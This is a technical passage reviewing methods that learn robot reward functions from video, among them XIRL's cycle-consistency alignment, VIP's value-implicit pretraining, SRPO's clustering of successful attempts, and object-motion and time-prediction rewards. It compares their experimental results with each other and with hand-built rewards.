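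Dwibedi and colleagues also tried a loss that treats all wrong frames as equally wrong. The squared error penalises a return to the next frame less than a return to the far end of the video. Their version of the squared error also divides it by the spread of the return weights and penalises a wide spread, while Zakka and colleagues use the plain squared error.

The loss checks only whether matching a frame to another video and back returns the original frame, not whether the match in the other video was correct. If an encoder matched the start of one video to the end of the other and vice versa, every frame could still return to itself. However, one encoder has to process all the videos, and *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (Kumar, Zamora and colleagues, 2022) explains that this favours features that most of the videos share and that change in a consistent order.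 Blocks gradually filling a zone are such a feature, while the shape of the agent is not. The method therefore depends on every video showing the same stages.

### One body held out at a time

XIRL's encoder is a standard image-recognition network with a new final layer that outputs 32 numbers. Zakka and colleagues train it for about half an hour on videos of all the available bodies mixed together, without labels identifying the body. They then freeze it and give a new agent the scaled reward −d²/κ, where d is the distance from the agent's current latent to the goal, the mean latent of the videos' final frames.

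XIRL was tested on X-MAGICAL, a simulated sweeping task. An agent has to push three blocks from random positions into a zone at the top of a flat arena seen from above. Three of the four agents are sticks that differ only in length, and the fourth is a disc with two arms that can close around a block.

| Body | Average demonstration | Practice on the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Long stick | 48.0 steps | 75,000 steps |
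| Medium stick | 59.9 steps | 225,000 steps |
| Short stick | 81.7 steps | 500,000 steps |
| Gripper | 110.8 steps | 500,000 steps |

The researchers made 1,000 successful demonstrations for each body by training policies on the task's true reward, the fraction of blocks in the zone, and discarding failures. As with the Universal Planning Network, someone had to specify a reward before the encoder could learn one.

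In each of four experiments, XIRL trained an encoder on videos of three bodies and used it to compute rewards for the held-out fourth. The policy received the positions of the agent and blocks directly, so the camera images affected only its reward. This makes the comparison between encoders less confounded than in experiments where the policy also uses the latents. Policies for the held-out bodies learned considerably faster with XIRL than with a classifier that recognises final frames, the method of Gupta and colleagues with frames matched by time, or a time-contrastive network.

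In *Robot See, Robot Do*, Zakka and Zeng (2022) describe XIRL as roughly two to four times as sample-efficient as the alternatives. They give this figure most specifically for the short stick and the gripper, compared with some of the other methods, when the encoder's training videos included the agent's own body. The time-contrastive network was the single-camera version, which had failed at pouring, so these experiments don't show that XIRL is better than training with two cameras. Both encoders used distance to the mean goal as the reward, so a time-indexed reward doesn't confound the comparison.

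The team also trained an encoder only on real videos of people pushing a puck, and used it to reward a simulated Sawyer arm for doing the same. Zakka and Zeng report that XIRL reached 80% of full performance about 85% faster than an earlier method, Reinforcement Learning with Videos, which, unlike XIRL, needed people to label matching human and robot frames. The earlier method's results came from its original paper, which used a different implementation of the learning algorithm, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. It is also unclear whether the arm learned from latent distance alone. Zakka and colleagues write that they do not use the environment's reward, but Kumar and colleagues later wrote that XIRL used it as additional supervision.

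Zakka and colleagues filmed 93 real-world demonstrations of people moving five pens from a table to one cup and then to another, using bare hands, gloves, or tools such as tongs and tweezers. The average time ranged from 11 seconds with a hand to 38 seconds with a pair of clamps. They trained an encoder on some of these videos and tested how its reward scored successes and failures in others, but they did not train a policy on a real robot.

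### Leaving out the scene and the body

The bodies in the sweeping task all work in similar-looking scenes. Kumar and colleagues changed the colours and other details between training the encoder and using it as a reward. With XIRL, a held-out gripper then succeeded in 35% of attempts and a held-out long stick in 56%.

Their own method removes most information about appearance before training. An object detector draws a box around each object, so a human hand and a robot gripper both become boxes without colour or texture. A network computes the latent from the corners of the boxes and the distances between their centres, and is trained with the same cycle loss. Success rose to 58% for the gripper and 99% for the long stick.

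They also trained encoders on videos of people, used the encoders to reward a simulated xArm, and ran the finished policies on a real one, with 15 trials per task:

| Task on the real arm | XIRL | Object boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a marker | 26% | 86% |
| Pushing a cube | 27% | 60% |
| Putting a peg in a box | 6% | 53% |

These policies were trained in simulation, so the experiment does not show that either reward would work for training on a physical robot. It does show that XIRL's distances can become much less reliable when the training videos look nothing like the robot's surroundings. The boxes, however, depend on a good detector and cannot show how full a cup is, which was one of the things the time-contrastive encoder had to learn.

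In *Learn what matters*, Franzmeyer, Torr and Henriques (2022) use statistics to find the parts of a state that matter to the task. They collect pairs of consecutive states from recordings of an expert, and make false pairs by drawing two states at random. For each coordinate of the state, they measure how well its values in a pair indicate whether the pair is real, then keep the most informative coordinates. In the sweeping task, the blocks' positions scored clearly higher than the agent's position.

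Franzmeyer and colleagues then rewarded the learner for approaching the average final state of the demonstrations, as XIRL does, but measured the distance only in those coordinates. They trained the gripper from the long stick's demonstrations and vice versa. Both agents scored close to the maximum and consistently did better than with XIRL. However, the version of XIRL they tested was modified to use coordinates instead of images and to learn from a single body. XIRL relies on comparing several bodies to find what they have in common, so this version lacked its main source of information. The result is therefore good evidence for leaving the body out of the distance, but weak evidence against aligning videos. Franzmeyer and colleagues say their method needs more work before it can handle images.

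It isn't always clear what belongs to the task and what belongs to the body. For example, a humanoid imitating a cheetah could be meant to crawl like one or simply to walk in the same direction. One study of simulated running tasks used a different kind of reward, based on adversarial imitation, and varied how many of the expert's coordinates to keep. With three coordinates, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged "half-cheetah" learned to lie on the floor and push themselves forward. With more, they held themselves up for longer, as the expert did, but generally covered less distance. An encoder that ignores the body completely leaves the agent free to find its own method, including one a designer might not want.

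### Demonstrations that fail

Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, tested XIRL on videos that did not all end in success. They degraded policies that could do the sweeping task by adding random actions. For each of three bodies, they collected 200 training videos, split evenly by how many blocks reached the zone. The encoder then provided the reward for a body it had not seen, a medium stick.

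The stick failed to get even one block close to the zone. Mattson and colleagues suspect that the alignment caused this failure. Cycle-consistency pushes the last frame of a failed attempt towards the last frame of a successful one, so failures can end up close to the goal in latent space. The size of the dataset was not the problem, because an encoder trained on 200 successful videos per body did better than every other method in the study. The choice of goal was not the problem either, because they computed the goal latent from images of known successes.

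Human judgements about the videos could supply the missing information. One method asks which of two videos is better and trains a network to give every frame a score. If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of the two videos, the model's probability that a person prefers the first is

e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)),

and training fits the scores to 5,000 such comparisons. This reward involves no goal image or latent distance. Mattson and colleagues also fitted −d² to the same kind of preferences and got nearly identical results, because an encoder that is still training can adjust to almost any goal latent.

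A second method keeps latent distance as the reward, but sorts the videos into 18 groups by quality and applies the cycle loss only within each group, so that failures align with similar failures. Both methods recovered much of the lost performance, and the preference scores did slightly better, but neither method matched an encoder trained only on successes. The preference-trained reward also led the stick to push as many blocks as it could in one go, and it offered little more reward after the second block. Training an encoder on ranked sets of three videos did not help much, even with more data.

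A program, not people, generated the study's judgements from the task's true reward, which made them more consistent than human ratings would be. Labelling effort would also matter in practice, since sorting takes about 600 ratings instead of 5,000 comparisons. Even 600 ratings remove part of XIRL's appeal, which is that it needs no labels beyond a collection of successful videos.

### Aligning people and robots since 2025

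The 2026 survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* still lists XIRL as a way to get rewards from human video. Several newer systems keep the alignment but use it for imitation instead of reward. For example, *BATCH* (Liu and Song, 2026) aligns video from people wearing camera glasses with video from a two-armed robot. The people worked about twice as fast as the robot when putting objects in a container, and 3.4 times as fast when placing a cup on a saucer.

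BATCH changes temporal cycle-consistency in two ways. A task with repeated movements can give a frame several good matches in the other video, and averaging their latents may produce one that matches none of them. BATCH therefore keeps several possible matches and sends each one back separately. Human videos also contain moments with no robot counterpart. For these, a small network gives each frame i a relevance weight bᵢ between 0 and 1, and the loss becomes

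Lᵢ = bᵢℓᵢ + (1 − bᵢ)/ℓᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the frame's cycle loss. If ℓᵢ is 0.1, a weight of 1 gives a total of 0.1 and a weight of 0 gives 10. If ℓᵢ is 5, the totals are 5 and 0.2. Training therefore raises the weight of frames that return accurately and lowers the weight of those that don't, without anyone marking the irrelevant parts.

After training, dynamic time warping uses the latent distances to match whole segments. Liu and Song checked the matches against hand-labelled phases of each task. The table gives the share of matched frames that were in the same phase, for human videos filmed in the robot's own setting and in new places.

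| Matching method | Container, same setting | Container, new places | Cup, same setting | Cup, new places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATCH | 69.0% | 57.8% | 64.8% | 71.7% |
| BATCH without time warping | 61.8% | 24.7% | 61.9% | 70.8% |
| General image encoder (DINOv3) with time warping | 39.4% | 42.3% | 48.9% | 22.1% |
| Same fraction of the video | 34.9% | 25.5% | 32.5% | 60.4% |

Stretching the videos to equal length achieves little in most cases, as the last row shows. BATCH is much better, but it still puts more than a quarter of the frames in the wrong phase. An error that large may do more harm in a reward that an agent tries to maximise than in imitation, where many examples contribute to the policy.

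Liu and Song used the matched segments to train a model that predicts future video and robot actions. On real robots, in situations that appeared only in the human videos, the model did 45% better on average than the same model trained on human and robot data without the step that translates human video into robot video. Pairing the videos at random made the results worse on both tasks. The method needs robot demonstrations, and Liu and Song expect it to struggle when people and robots use very different strategies or do the steps in a different order. Zakka and colleagues designed XIRL to handle such differences, using an encoder that maps different strategies to a common measure of progress.

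*HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also places human and robot videos on a common scale of task progress. The robot uses this scale to find its place in a person's video, predicts what its own cameras should see next, and works out its actions from that prediction. After watching one human video, a real two-armed robot succeeded in 62% of attempts at new tasks with no further training, compared with about 19% for the best earlier method that used a single video. HOST avoids the many practice attempts per task that learning from a latent-distance reward would have required, but it first had to learn from more than 190,000 robot recordings.

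Newer work on rewards often does not use latent distance. *TimeRewarder* (2025) trains a network to predict the time between two frames of an expert's video and uses the prediction to measure progress. It can learn partly from human videos when robot videos are scarce, but has trouble with frequent back-and-forth movements. *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (2026) translates the agent's camera images into the expert's visual style, then bases the reward on how probable the result is under a video-prediction model. This reward correlated well with the true reward on recorded images from a real robot, but neither this paper nor XIRL trains a physical robot with its reward.

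## Encoders pretrained on general human and robot video

XIRL and similar methods need videos of the task that the robot has to learn. Training a robot to open a microwave, for example, first requires footage of other agents opening microwaves. VIP (value-implicit pre-training) aims to remove this requirement by training an encoder once, on videos of people's everyday activities, and then using it to compute rewards for any task that a goal image can describe. If this worked reliably, new tasks and robots would not need new encoders.

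Ma and colleagues trained VIP on part of Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of people's daily activities around the world. They used about 72,000 clips of 10 to 150 frames each, or 4.3 million frames. The clips contain no data from the robots or tasks in their experiments.

### Goal-reaching without actions

Ma and colleagues treat each clip as a successful attempt to reach its last frame. The imagined reward is −1 at every frame before the goal and 0 at the goal. A frame's value, the discounted sum of future rewards, therefore depends only on how many steps remain. With their discount factor of 0.98, a frame ten steps from the end has a value of −9.15, and the next frame −8.31.

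Learning a policy from these attempts would require knowing the actions, which the clips don't record. The researchers nevertheless start from a policy problem: find the human policy that collects the most reward, minus a penalty for departing from the behaviour in the videos. They then use *Fenchel duality*, a technique from convex optimisation that can turn a maximisation over one set of unknowns into a minimisation over another. The new unknown is the value function V, and for a given goal the dual problem is to minimise

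(1 − γ) E[V(first)] + log E[exp(r + γV(next) − V(now))],

where E denotes an average, first over the opening frames of clips and then over pairs of consecutive frames.

This expression contains no actions. In the policy problem, an action affects future reward only through the frame it leads to, which the video already shows. Leaving out actions assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. If results varied, the one recorded outcome would have to replace an average over the possible outcomes.

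The quantity r + γV(next) − V(now) is the *temporal-difference error*. It is zero when the value of a frame equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next frame. The two values above meet this condition, since −1 + 0.98 × (−8.31) = −9.15 to within rounding.

Ma and colleagues do not train a separate network to estimate V. They set it equal to the negative latent distance:

V = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖.

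VIP has no separate value network, so the distance between latents has to represent the number of steps. This makes the encoder useful as a reward. With a separate value network, the distances could stay meaningless, as they did in the imitation networks that Srinivas and colleagues tested.

### The loss, term by term

Write d for the latent distance from a frame to the last frame of its clip. VIP's training minimises

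L = (1 − γ) d(first) + log E[exp(1 + γd(next) − d(now))].

The first term pulls the opening frame towards the goal. On its own, it would give every frame the same latent.

The second term prevents this by requiring each frame to be about one step further from the goal than the next. Suppose the current frame is at distance 5. If the next frame is at distance 4, the exponential is e^(−0.08), or 0.92. If the next frame is also at distance 5, the exponential is 2.5, and if it is at distance 6, the exponential is 6.6. Frames where the distance rises therefore dominate the average, so training reduces those rises most strongly.

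Training uses random sections of the clips, and the last frame of each section is its goal. The encoder therefore has to give useful distances over both short and long intervals. For each section, the program also adds three pairs of frames from other videos to the second term.

The derivation is looser than it looks. In the dual problem, the value function makes the expression small, while the encoder makes the resulting minimum large. VIP uses a single set of distances for both and trains it only in the encoder's direction. *TimeRewarder* shows that the resulting loss has no lower bound. If the distances in a clip of N steps equal the correct discounted values multiplied by c, the loss is 1 − cγ^N. For a ten-step clip, doubling the correct distances lowers the loss from 0.18 to −0.63, and larger multiples lower it further. (The same paper points out that the formula printed for VIP disagrees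 in sign with its code. The loss above follows the code.)

Training seems to give roughly the right distances multiplied by some constant, although nothing guarantees this. The constant doesn't affect which of two images is closer to the goal, but it matters when a method puts the reward into an exponential, as Ma and colleagues do on their real robot.

They also prove that if latent distance exactly matches the optimal value, the distance falls at every step of an optimal route. An exact match is a strong assumption, because Euclidean distance is the same in both directions and many actions are hard to undo. They acknowledge this limitation but say they did not see it affect their results.

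### Twelve kitchen tasks

Ma and colleagues first tested the frozen encoder on their twelve kitchen tasks, using a simulated seven-jointed Franka arm and three camera positions. Each goal image came from the end of a demonstration. In the easy version, the arm started 20 frames into that demonstration, usually near the relevant object, and had 50 steps to complete the task. In the hard version, it always started above the edge of the stove and had 100 steps.

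One set of tests used a planner that proposed 32 sequences of 12 actions at a time and favored those whose final image was closest to the goal in latent space. The planner tried each sequence in the simulator, so errors in a learned dynamics model could not affect the results. With this default planner, VIP solved about 30% of the tasks and was the only encoder to make real progress from the hard starts.

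The other set of experiments used reinforcement learning, with 500,000 steps of practice for the easy version and a million for the hard one. The reward at each step was the decrease in latent distance. VIP reached a 40% success rate overall, again well ahead of the other encoders. The planning test compares the rewards more cleanly, because in reinforcement learning each encoder also provided the policy's input. The reported success rates are the best reached so far in training, so a policy that later got worse kept its earlier score.

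These success rates are modest for a reward that is supposed to be universal, but the encoder was trained on video of people's hands in real homes and then used, without adjustment, to compute rewards for a simulated metal gripper. Ma and colleagues believe theirs was the first successful visual reward learned entirely from data outside the robot's domain.

This is partly because VIP's distances fall more smoothly during a successful attempt. In recordings of successful attempts on a real robot, the distance to the final frame rose on 24% of steps with VIP, compared with 32% to 44% for the other encoders. VIP therefore still penalised about a quarter of the steps, though some of these may have been small corrections away from the goal.

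Training on human video was not enough by itself to produce a strong reward. Two other methods trained on Ego4D gave much weaker rewards than VIP. One learned to recognise altered versions of the same image, and the other learned to fill in missing parts of images. A simpler value-based method, which only minimised the squared temporal-difference error, beat all the earlier encoders from easy starts but fell far behind VIP from hard ones. It lacks VIP's term that pulls the first frame towards the goal, which the researchers think helps keep VIP's distances useful over long intervals.

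### A good input can be a poor reward

*R3M* (Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2022) is the most informative comparison because it was trained on the same Ego4D clips with the same type of network. It has three training objectives. The first places frames that are close in time closer together in latent space than frames that are far apart in time or from different videos. The second uses written descriptions of the clips. A small network scores how well the change between two frames matches a description, and the score is trained to rise as the activity proceeds and to be higher for the right description than for a wrong one. The third keeps the latents small and sparse.

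R3M was built as a policy's input and tested with imitation learning, which needs no reward. It raised success on 12 simulated tasks by more than 20% over training from scratch and by more than 10% over the best earlier encoders. With 20 demonstrations per task, it also helped a real robot arm in a cluttered apartment learn tasks such as folding a towel.

R3M was slightly better than VIP as an input for imitation. When Ma and colleagues repeated this kind of test, the average success rates were 55.9% for R3M, 53.6% for VIP and 44.3% for CLIP, a general encoder trained to match images with captions. Yet R3M's latent distances gave a far worse reward than VIP's in the kitchen. R3M's latents clearly contained information that a policy could use, but the straight-line distance between them did not measure progress well.

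R3M's time objective only sorts frames into nearer and further ones, so the distance to a goal can have local bumps. VIP's objective connects each frame to the next, which restricts these bumps more. This difference plausibly explains the gap, but it doesn't show that a reward needs VIP's particular loss. *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models* (2025) compared several newer objectives using the same architecture and data. A simple triplet loss, which only requires one example to be closer than another, could be more robust to flawed attempts than more complex objectives. The models in that comparison also process language, so the result may not apply directly to VIP.

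### About twenty demonstrations on a real robot

Ma and colleagues next used VIP on a real Franka arm, without letting it practise. For each of four tasks, they recorded a small dataset by guiding the arm by hand. Three of the datasets had 20 successful demonstrations each, and the fourth, for closing a drawer, had 10 successes and 20 failures. The goal for each task was the mean latent of the final frames.

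The policy was trained with *reward-weighted regression*. This method copies the recorded actions, as plain imitation does, but weights each one by e^(τR) instead of equally. Here R is the fall in latent distance on that step, and τ sets how strongly the reward matters. With τ = 0.1, a step that brings the latent 5 units closer to the goal gets a weight of 1.65, and a step that moves it 5 units away gets 0.61.

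| Task | VIP, reward-weighted | VIP, plain imitation | R3M, reward-weighted | R3M, plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100% | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Push a bottle | 90% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Put a toy melon on a plate | 60% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Fold a towel | 90% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The first two columns give good evidence about VIP's reward because the policy's input, the data and the network are the same in both, and only the weights differ. The weights raised average success over the four tasks from 32.5% to 85%. Each figure comes from only ten trials, but the improvement appears on every task and is too large to dismiss as noise.

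The comparison with R3M is harder to interpret because its policy received different inputs and, on the two harder tasks, had no successes for the weights to build on. The researchers also used the same τ for both encoders on each task. If one encoder's distances are much larger than the other's, the same τ can produce strong weighting for one encoder and almost none for the other.

They also trained a VIP encoder from scratch on the small dataset for each task. Every policy that used it failed in every trial, and the robot's safety system stopped almost every attempt. The researchers attribute this to overfitting. Plain imitation on these latents failed too, so the encoder was inadequate as an input, and the experiment is weak evidence about its reward. A policy trained from scratch on the same data, with no separate encoder, succeeded in 30% of trials on the drawer task and 40% on the bottle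 task.

More task videos may not fully solve this. *TimeRewarder* trained VIP's objective on 100 videos of each simulated task, starting from a network pretrained on images and captions. On a window-opening task, the latents roughly tracked progress in the training videos but did so less well in new ones, and they did not clearly separate successes from failures. This supports the case for broad pretraining, though the paper's own method did better with the same starting network and number of videos.

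VIP therefore transferred from human videos to a real robot, but its latent distances were used only to set how closely the policy copied each demonstrated action. This did not test how well the distances score new behaviour that a robot finds while trying to increase its reward.

### Grading failures against successes

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SRPO*, use a pretrained encoder to compare whole attempts instead of single images. Their method, Self-Referential Policy Optimization, improves a *vision-language-action model*, a large policy that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Such models often learn from a sparse reward, so an attempt that drops a cup just before reaching the shelf earns the same as one that never touches the cup. SRPO gives the first attempt partial credit:

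1. The policy makes a batch of attempts, and a success signal from the environment marks those that completed the task.
2. V-JEPA 2, a world model pretrained on a large amount of video, turns the full video of each attempt into a latent.
3. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN groups the latents of the successful attempts. It finds dense groups without needing to know in advance how many there are, so different ways of doing a task can form different clusters.
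4. The program computes the squared distance from each failed attempt to the nearest cluster centre.
5. Each success earns 1, and each failure earns less than 0.8, with more for a smaller distance.

If D is a failure's distance, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the distances of all the failures, its reward is

0.8 / (1 + e^((D − m)/s)).

For example, three failures at distances 2, 4 and 6 receive rewards of about 0.62, 0.40 and 0.18. The policy update then makes attempts more likely if they scored above their group's average and less likely if they scored below it.

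A true success signal is still necessary, because V-JEPA 2 is not used to judge whether the robot has finished, and failures can only be scored by comparing them with successful attempts. A bad encoder can do only limited harm, because a failure that looks exactly like a success still earns less than a real success. A policy also cannot collect extra reward by staying near the goal, since each attempt receives a single score. However, the encoder can still steer the policy towards the wrong kind of failure.

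SRPO grades each failure relative to the others in the batch, so the grades can distinguish better failures from worse ones but can't measure absolute progress over training. A failure at the mean distance always gets 0.40, and if every failure moves closer to success by the same amount, their rewards don't change.

Fei and colleagues tested SRPO on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. They began with a policy trained on one demonstration per task. Each of the four groups below contains ten tasks.

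| Task group | Before SRPO | After SRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial arrangements | 63.6% | 98.8% |
| Different objects | 54.9% | 100.0% |
| Different goals | 59.6% | 99.4% |
| Long tasks | 17.3% | 98.6% |
| Average | 48.9% | 99.2% |

The policy needed 59 to 219 training updates, depending on the group. The latent distances account for only part of the improvement, since an earlier method that used the success signal alone had reached 96.9%. SRPO's partial credit mainly sped up learning, especially on long tasks.

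The choice of encoder made a large difference. When Fei and colleagues replaced V-JEPA 2 with ImageBind, a general-purpose encoder, the policy learned quickly at first but levelled off at about 85%. With pixel distance, it learned much more slowly. They argue that ImageBind lacks the physical concepts that matter for robots. That may be true, but the two encoders differ in training data and objectives, so the cause can't be determined from this test. The pixel version also compared only final frames, which put it at a further disadvantage.

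Two other tests support using the policy's own successes as references. When the researchers used 50 fixed expert attempts per task instead, training took nearly 1.4 times as many steps and ended with a lower success rate. They suggest that fixed examples become less useful as the policy finds new ways to do the task. When they compared failures with the nearest single success instead of a cluster centre, learning was about as fast at first but slower later. A single success can include a fumble, and a failure with the same fumble would then get too high a reward.

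When a batch contains no successes, the method has nothing to compare the failures with. This can happen in long navigation tasks even if the agent has succeeded before, so *NavDecision* (2026) stores earlier successes and compares later failures with them. This helps an agent that succeeds occasionally, but one that has never succeeded still has no reference.

Fei and colleagues also used their progress scores with a real xArm on five tasks: putting an apple or a pear on a plate, folding a towel, wiping a whiteboard and picking out a playing card. They recorded demonstrations and trained on those rather than having the robot practice, because of safety concerns and the time needed to reset each scene. In training, they gave more weight to steps that increased the progress score more. Compared with ordinary imitation, this improved success by an average of 66.8% for one vision-language-action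 model and 86.7% for another.

As with VIP, the real robot learned only from recorded behaviour, not by trial and error.

### Reusing the policy's own encoder

A vision-language-action model already contains a visual encoder, so the reward may not need a separate one. Schaffer and colleagues would use the policy's own encoder to compare attempts with stored successes from the demonstrations used to train the policy. Adding a task would then require a new set of final images but no new reward model.

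They plan to keep the existing policy fixed and use the reward to train a second, smaller policy that corrects its movements. If they later update the whole model, a frozen copy of the encoder would compute the reward. The planned tests include objects beside the container, objects still held above it, and the wrong object inside it. People who don't know the reward scores would judge success independently.

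This reward has no results yet, and the comparison between R3M and VIP is a reason for caution. The proposal needs less from latent distance than VIP does, because it scores only the end of an attempt. But it must still distinguish a cube resting in a container from one held just above it, and that difference may be small in latent space.

### Rewarding object motion

Verghese and Atkeson argue that distance to a final frame is a poor quantity to learn from human video, because people pause, get distracted and do two things at once. If someone opening a microwave stops for 40 frames to answer a question, every earlier frame appears 40 frames further from completion. The videos also mostly show successes, so they give the encoder few examples of a person making the right movements without completing the task.

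The method learns how objects should move at each moment. For a given task, it finds matching clips in Ego4D and another collection of household videos, tracks points on the relevant objects, and trains a network to predict where each point will go next. The network receives the current image, the positions of the points, and the fraction of the task's time that has passed.

While the robot practises, the program compares the predicted motion of each point, p, with the motion it observes, q. The reward for one step is the sum, over all the points, of

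max(0, cos(p, q)).

A point that moves in the predicted direction scores 1, and one that moves at right angles to it or backwards scores 0. If the robot's hand moves but the microwave door doesn't, the robot gets no reward. A pause in a human video affects the prediction for that moment but not for every earlier frame.

Verghese and Atkeson compared this reward with VIP's on a real Franka arm. For each task, they first trained a policy on ten demonstrations. They then used reinforcement learning to train small corrections to the policy's actions over 100 episodes on the robot, which took 60 to 90 minutes. The table gives the average success rate over three runs, each followed by 20 test trials.

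| Task | Before practice | Practice with VIP's reward | Practice with the motion reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45.0% | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| Fold a cloth | 45.0% | 8.3% | 73.3% |
| Wipe a counter | 40.0% | 21.7% | 56.7% |

Practice with VIP's reward made the robot worse at all three tasks. The goal image for folding showed the gripper above the two stacked corners of the cloth. In one run, the robot learned to skip the first corner, move its gripper straight to the opposite one and stop there. This matched the arm's position in the goal image but left the cloth unfolded. In one attempt at the microwave task, the robot missed the handle but pulled back anyway. VIP still gave it some positive reward, while the motion reward gave it none because the door had not moved.

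Ma and colleagues reported 90% success at folding a towel with the same pretrained encoder, against 8.3% here. The robots, goals and scenes differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is consistent with how the two teams used the reward. Ma and colleagues used reward-weighted regression, which can only change the weight given to actions in the demonstrations, most of which were successful. A robot that learns through practice can try new actions, so the reward has to be low for the wrong ones.

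The short practice period also made errors in VIP's reward more harmful, because a policy with more experience can sometimes get past a misleading part of the reward. In simulation, where policies practised for 300,000 steps instead of about 15,000, VIP did about as well as the motion reward at opening a cabinet, though still worse at opening a microwave.

The motion reward doesn't penalize moving an object backwards, so a robot could in principle gain reward by repeatedly opening and closing a door, although the network's information about elapsed time may reduce this incentive. The reward also depends on good object tracking. Most importantly, Verghese and Atkeson have so far trained a separate motion model for each task, which gives up VIP's main advantage of needing only a new goal image. They hope to train a single model that takes its task from a written instruction.

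## Policies trained on latent distance against policies trained on hand-built rewards

The cleanest way to compare a learned reward with a hand-built one is to train two policies that differ only in their reward and count how often each completes the task. Few published comparisons are that clean, because the two rewards usually use different information, and often the policies do too. A higher success rate may therefore reflect the information available to the reward or the policy.

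### A wall between the agent and the goal

Suppose an agent starts at (0, 0) and must reach (0, 2), and a thin wall runs along y = 1 from x = −4 to x = 4. A shortest route goes around the end of the wall at (4, 1) and is 8.25 long. When the agent reaches that end, it has 4.12 left to travel, but its straight-line distance to the goal has risen from 2 to 4.12. A coordinate-based reward that uses straight-line distance is therefore lower there than at the start, even though the agent is halfway to the goal. If the agent instead walks straight up to the wall, its straight-line distance falls to 1, although it still has 8.12 to travel.

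How much harm this does depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the agent moves 0.1 per step and its reward is the negative distance. Without discounting, standing at the wall gives a higher total reward than going round if the episode lasts fewer than about 190 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, standing at the wall is better however long the episode lasts, with a return of about −104 against −137. With a factor of 0.995, the detour is better, at −163 against −204, but the agent has to go through more than thirty steps of worsening reward to discover this.

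A bonus for reaching the goal can also make the detour the better choice. In an undiscounted 100-step episode, a bonus above about 90 is enough. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* includes a one-time bonus when the arm comes within 3 cm of its goal, partly to offset the reward lost on detours around the pillars. The bonus corrects which policy earns the most reward, but it gives the agent no guidance until it has reached the goal at least once.

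### Obstacles in the 2018 experiments

Srinivas and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on a five-segment arm and a four-legged robot, both of which had to get round obstacles. The coordinate-based reward used the goal's true position and contained no information about the obstacles. The latent-distance reward used camera images, and its encoder had been trained on tens of thousands of demonstrations of routes round obstacles. An attempt succeeded if the arm's tip came within 5 cm of the goal, or the walking robot within 50 cm. Policies trained on the coordinate-based reward did poorly, as expected from the wall example, and those trained on the latent-distance reward did much better.

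This shows that a reward that accounts for obstacles can beat one that ignores them, but not that images make better rewards than coordinates. A programmer who knows where the robot and the walls are can compute the shortest open path with a standard search algorithm, then reward the robot for shortening it. In the wall example, that reward would improve all the way to the goal. Srinivas and colleagues did not test such a reward, and they point out that obstacles make a good formula hard to write. That objection is fair for the arm, because every segment has to clear the obstacles and the search would have to cover combinations of joint angles. It is much weaker for a robot walking across a flat floor.

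Hand-built navigation rewards can also include more than distance. *VLD* (2025) studies distances that a network learns from images, but trains its navigation policies on the simulator's true distance to the goal. The reward at each step is the decrease in that distance minus a penalty for facing the wrong way, and the policy also receives a bonus when it succeeds.

The pushing task compared latent distance with a stronger baseline, a hand-shaped reward computed from the true positions of the object and the goal. The policy trained on this reward received those positions instead of images. The other policy received the camera image and a reward from the encoder trained on random pokes. It nearly matched the first policy's success rate, even though it also had to work out positions from the image. This is good evidence that latent distance can replace a shaped reward on a simple contact task.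 However, only the objects' starting positions varied, while the goal stayed in one place, and a single task can't show how often this would work.

### Rewards for success alone

A sparse reward needs much less design work than a shaped one, so a learned dense reward should at least train policies faster than a sparse one. In the sweeping task used by Zakka and colleagues, the environment gives a reward once, at the end of the episode, based on the blocks' true positions, while XIRL's reward needs only images and a trained encoder. They found that agents sometimes learned in fewer steps from XIRL's reward than from the environment's. Agents could still eventually learn the task from the environment's reward, since policies trained on it had produced the demonstrations.

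The XIRL paper also compares its method with a sparse reward on a simulated arm that pushes a puck. One encoder learned from videos of people and another from only five simulated demonstrations. XIRL could again speed up learning. Since XIRL may also have used the environment's reward on this task, the result may measure how much latent distance adds to a success signal rather than how well it works alone.

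A more decisive test in VIP's kitchen experiments kept VIP's latents as the policy's input but replaced the latent-distance reward with a sparse reward for completing the task. These policies solved none of the tasks, whereas policies with the same input and VIP's dense reward reached a 40% success rate. Policies trained on the sparse reward did no better when given the simulator's true state instead of latents, so poor perception cannot explain the failure. The sparse reward was too rare to learn from within a million steps. The test did not include policies trained on the kitchen's carefully tuned dense reward, which is computed from the positions of the robot and the objects.

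### Predicting the time between frames

The most extensive comparison with hand-written dense rewards comes from *TimeRewarder*. Its reward is not a latent distance. A network encodes two frames of a video, joins their latents, and uses a final layer to predict how much time separates them. For frames u and v of an expert's video with T frames, the correct answer during training is

(v − u)/(T − 1).

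In a video of 101 frames, the correct prediction for the time from frame 20 to frame 45 is 0.25, and in reverse order it is −0.25. While the agent practises, its reward at each step is the predicted time from its previous camera frame to its current one, so the method needs no goal image. A step forward at the expert's pace earns about 0.01, and a step backwards should earn a negative reward.

Differences as small as 0.01 are hard to predict, so the training concentrates on them. It samples pairs of frames k steps apart with probability proportional to 1/k, so neighbouring frames are ten times as common as frames ten steps apart. The network predicts the time as a distribution over 20 bins covering the range from −1 to 1, rather than as a single number. A correct answer of 0.01 lies between the bins centred on −0.05 and 0.05, so the training target gives them weights of 40% and 60% respectively.

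When the network predicted a single number instead of using bins, success fell sharply on two tasks, putting a basketball in a basket and lifting a nut off a peg. Both require a long approach followed by one brief, decisive movement, which the simpler network's predictions smoothed out. Without reversed pairs, success fell sharply on the basketball task and on pushing a kettle with a stick, because the network scored failed grasps as partial progress.

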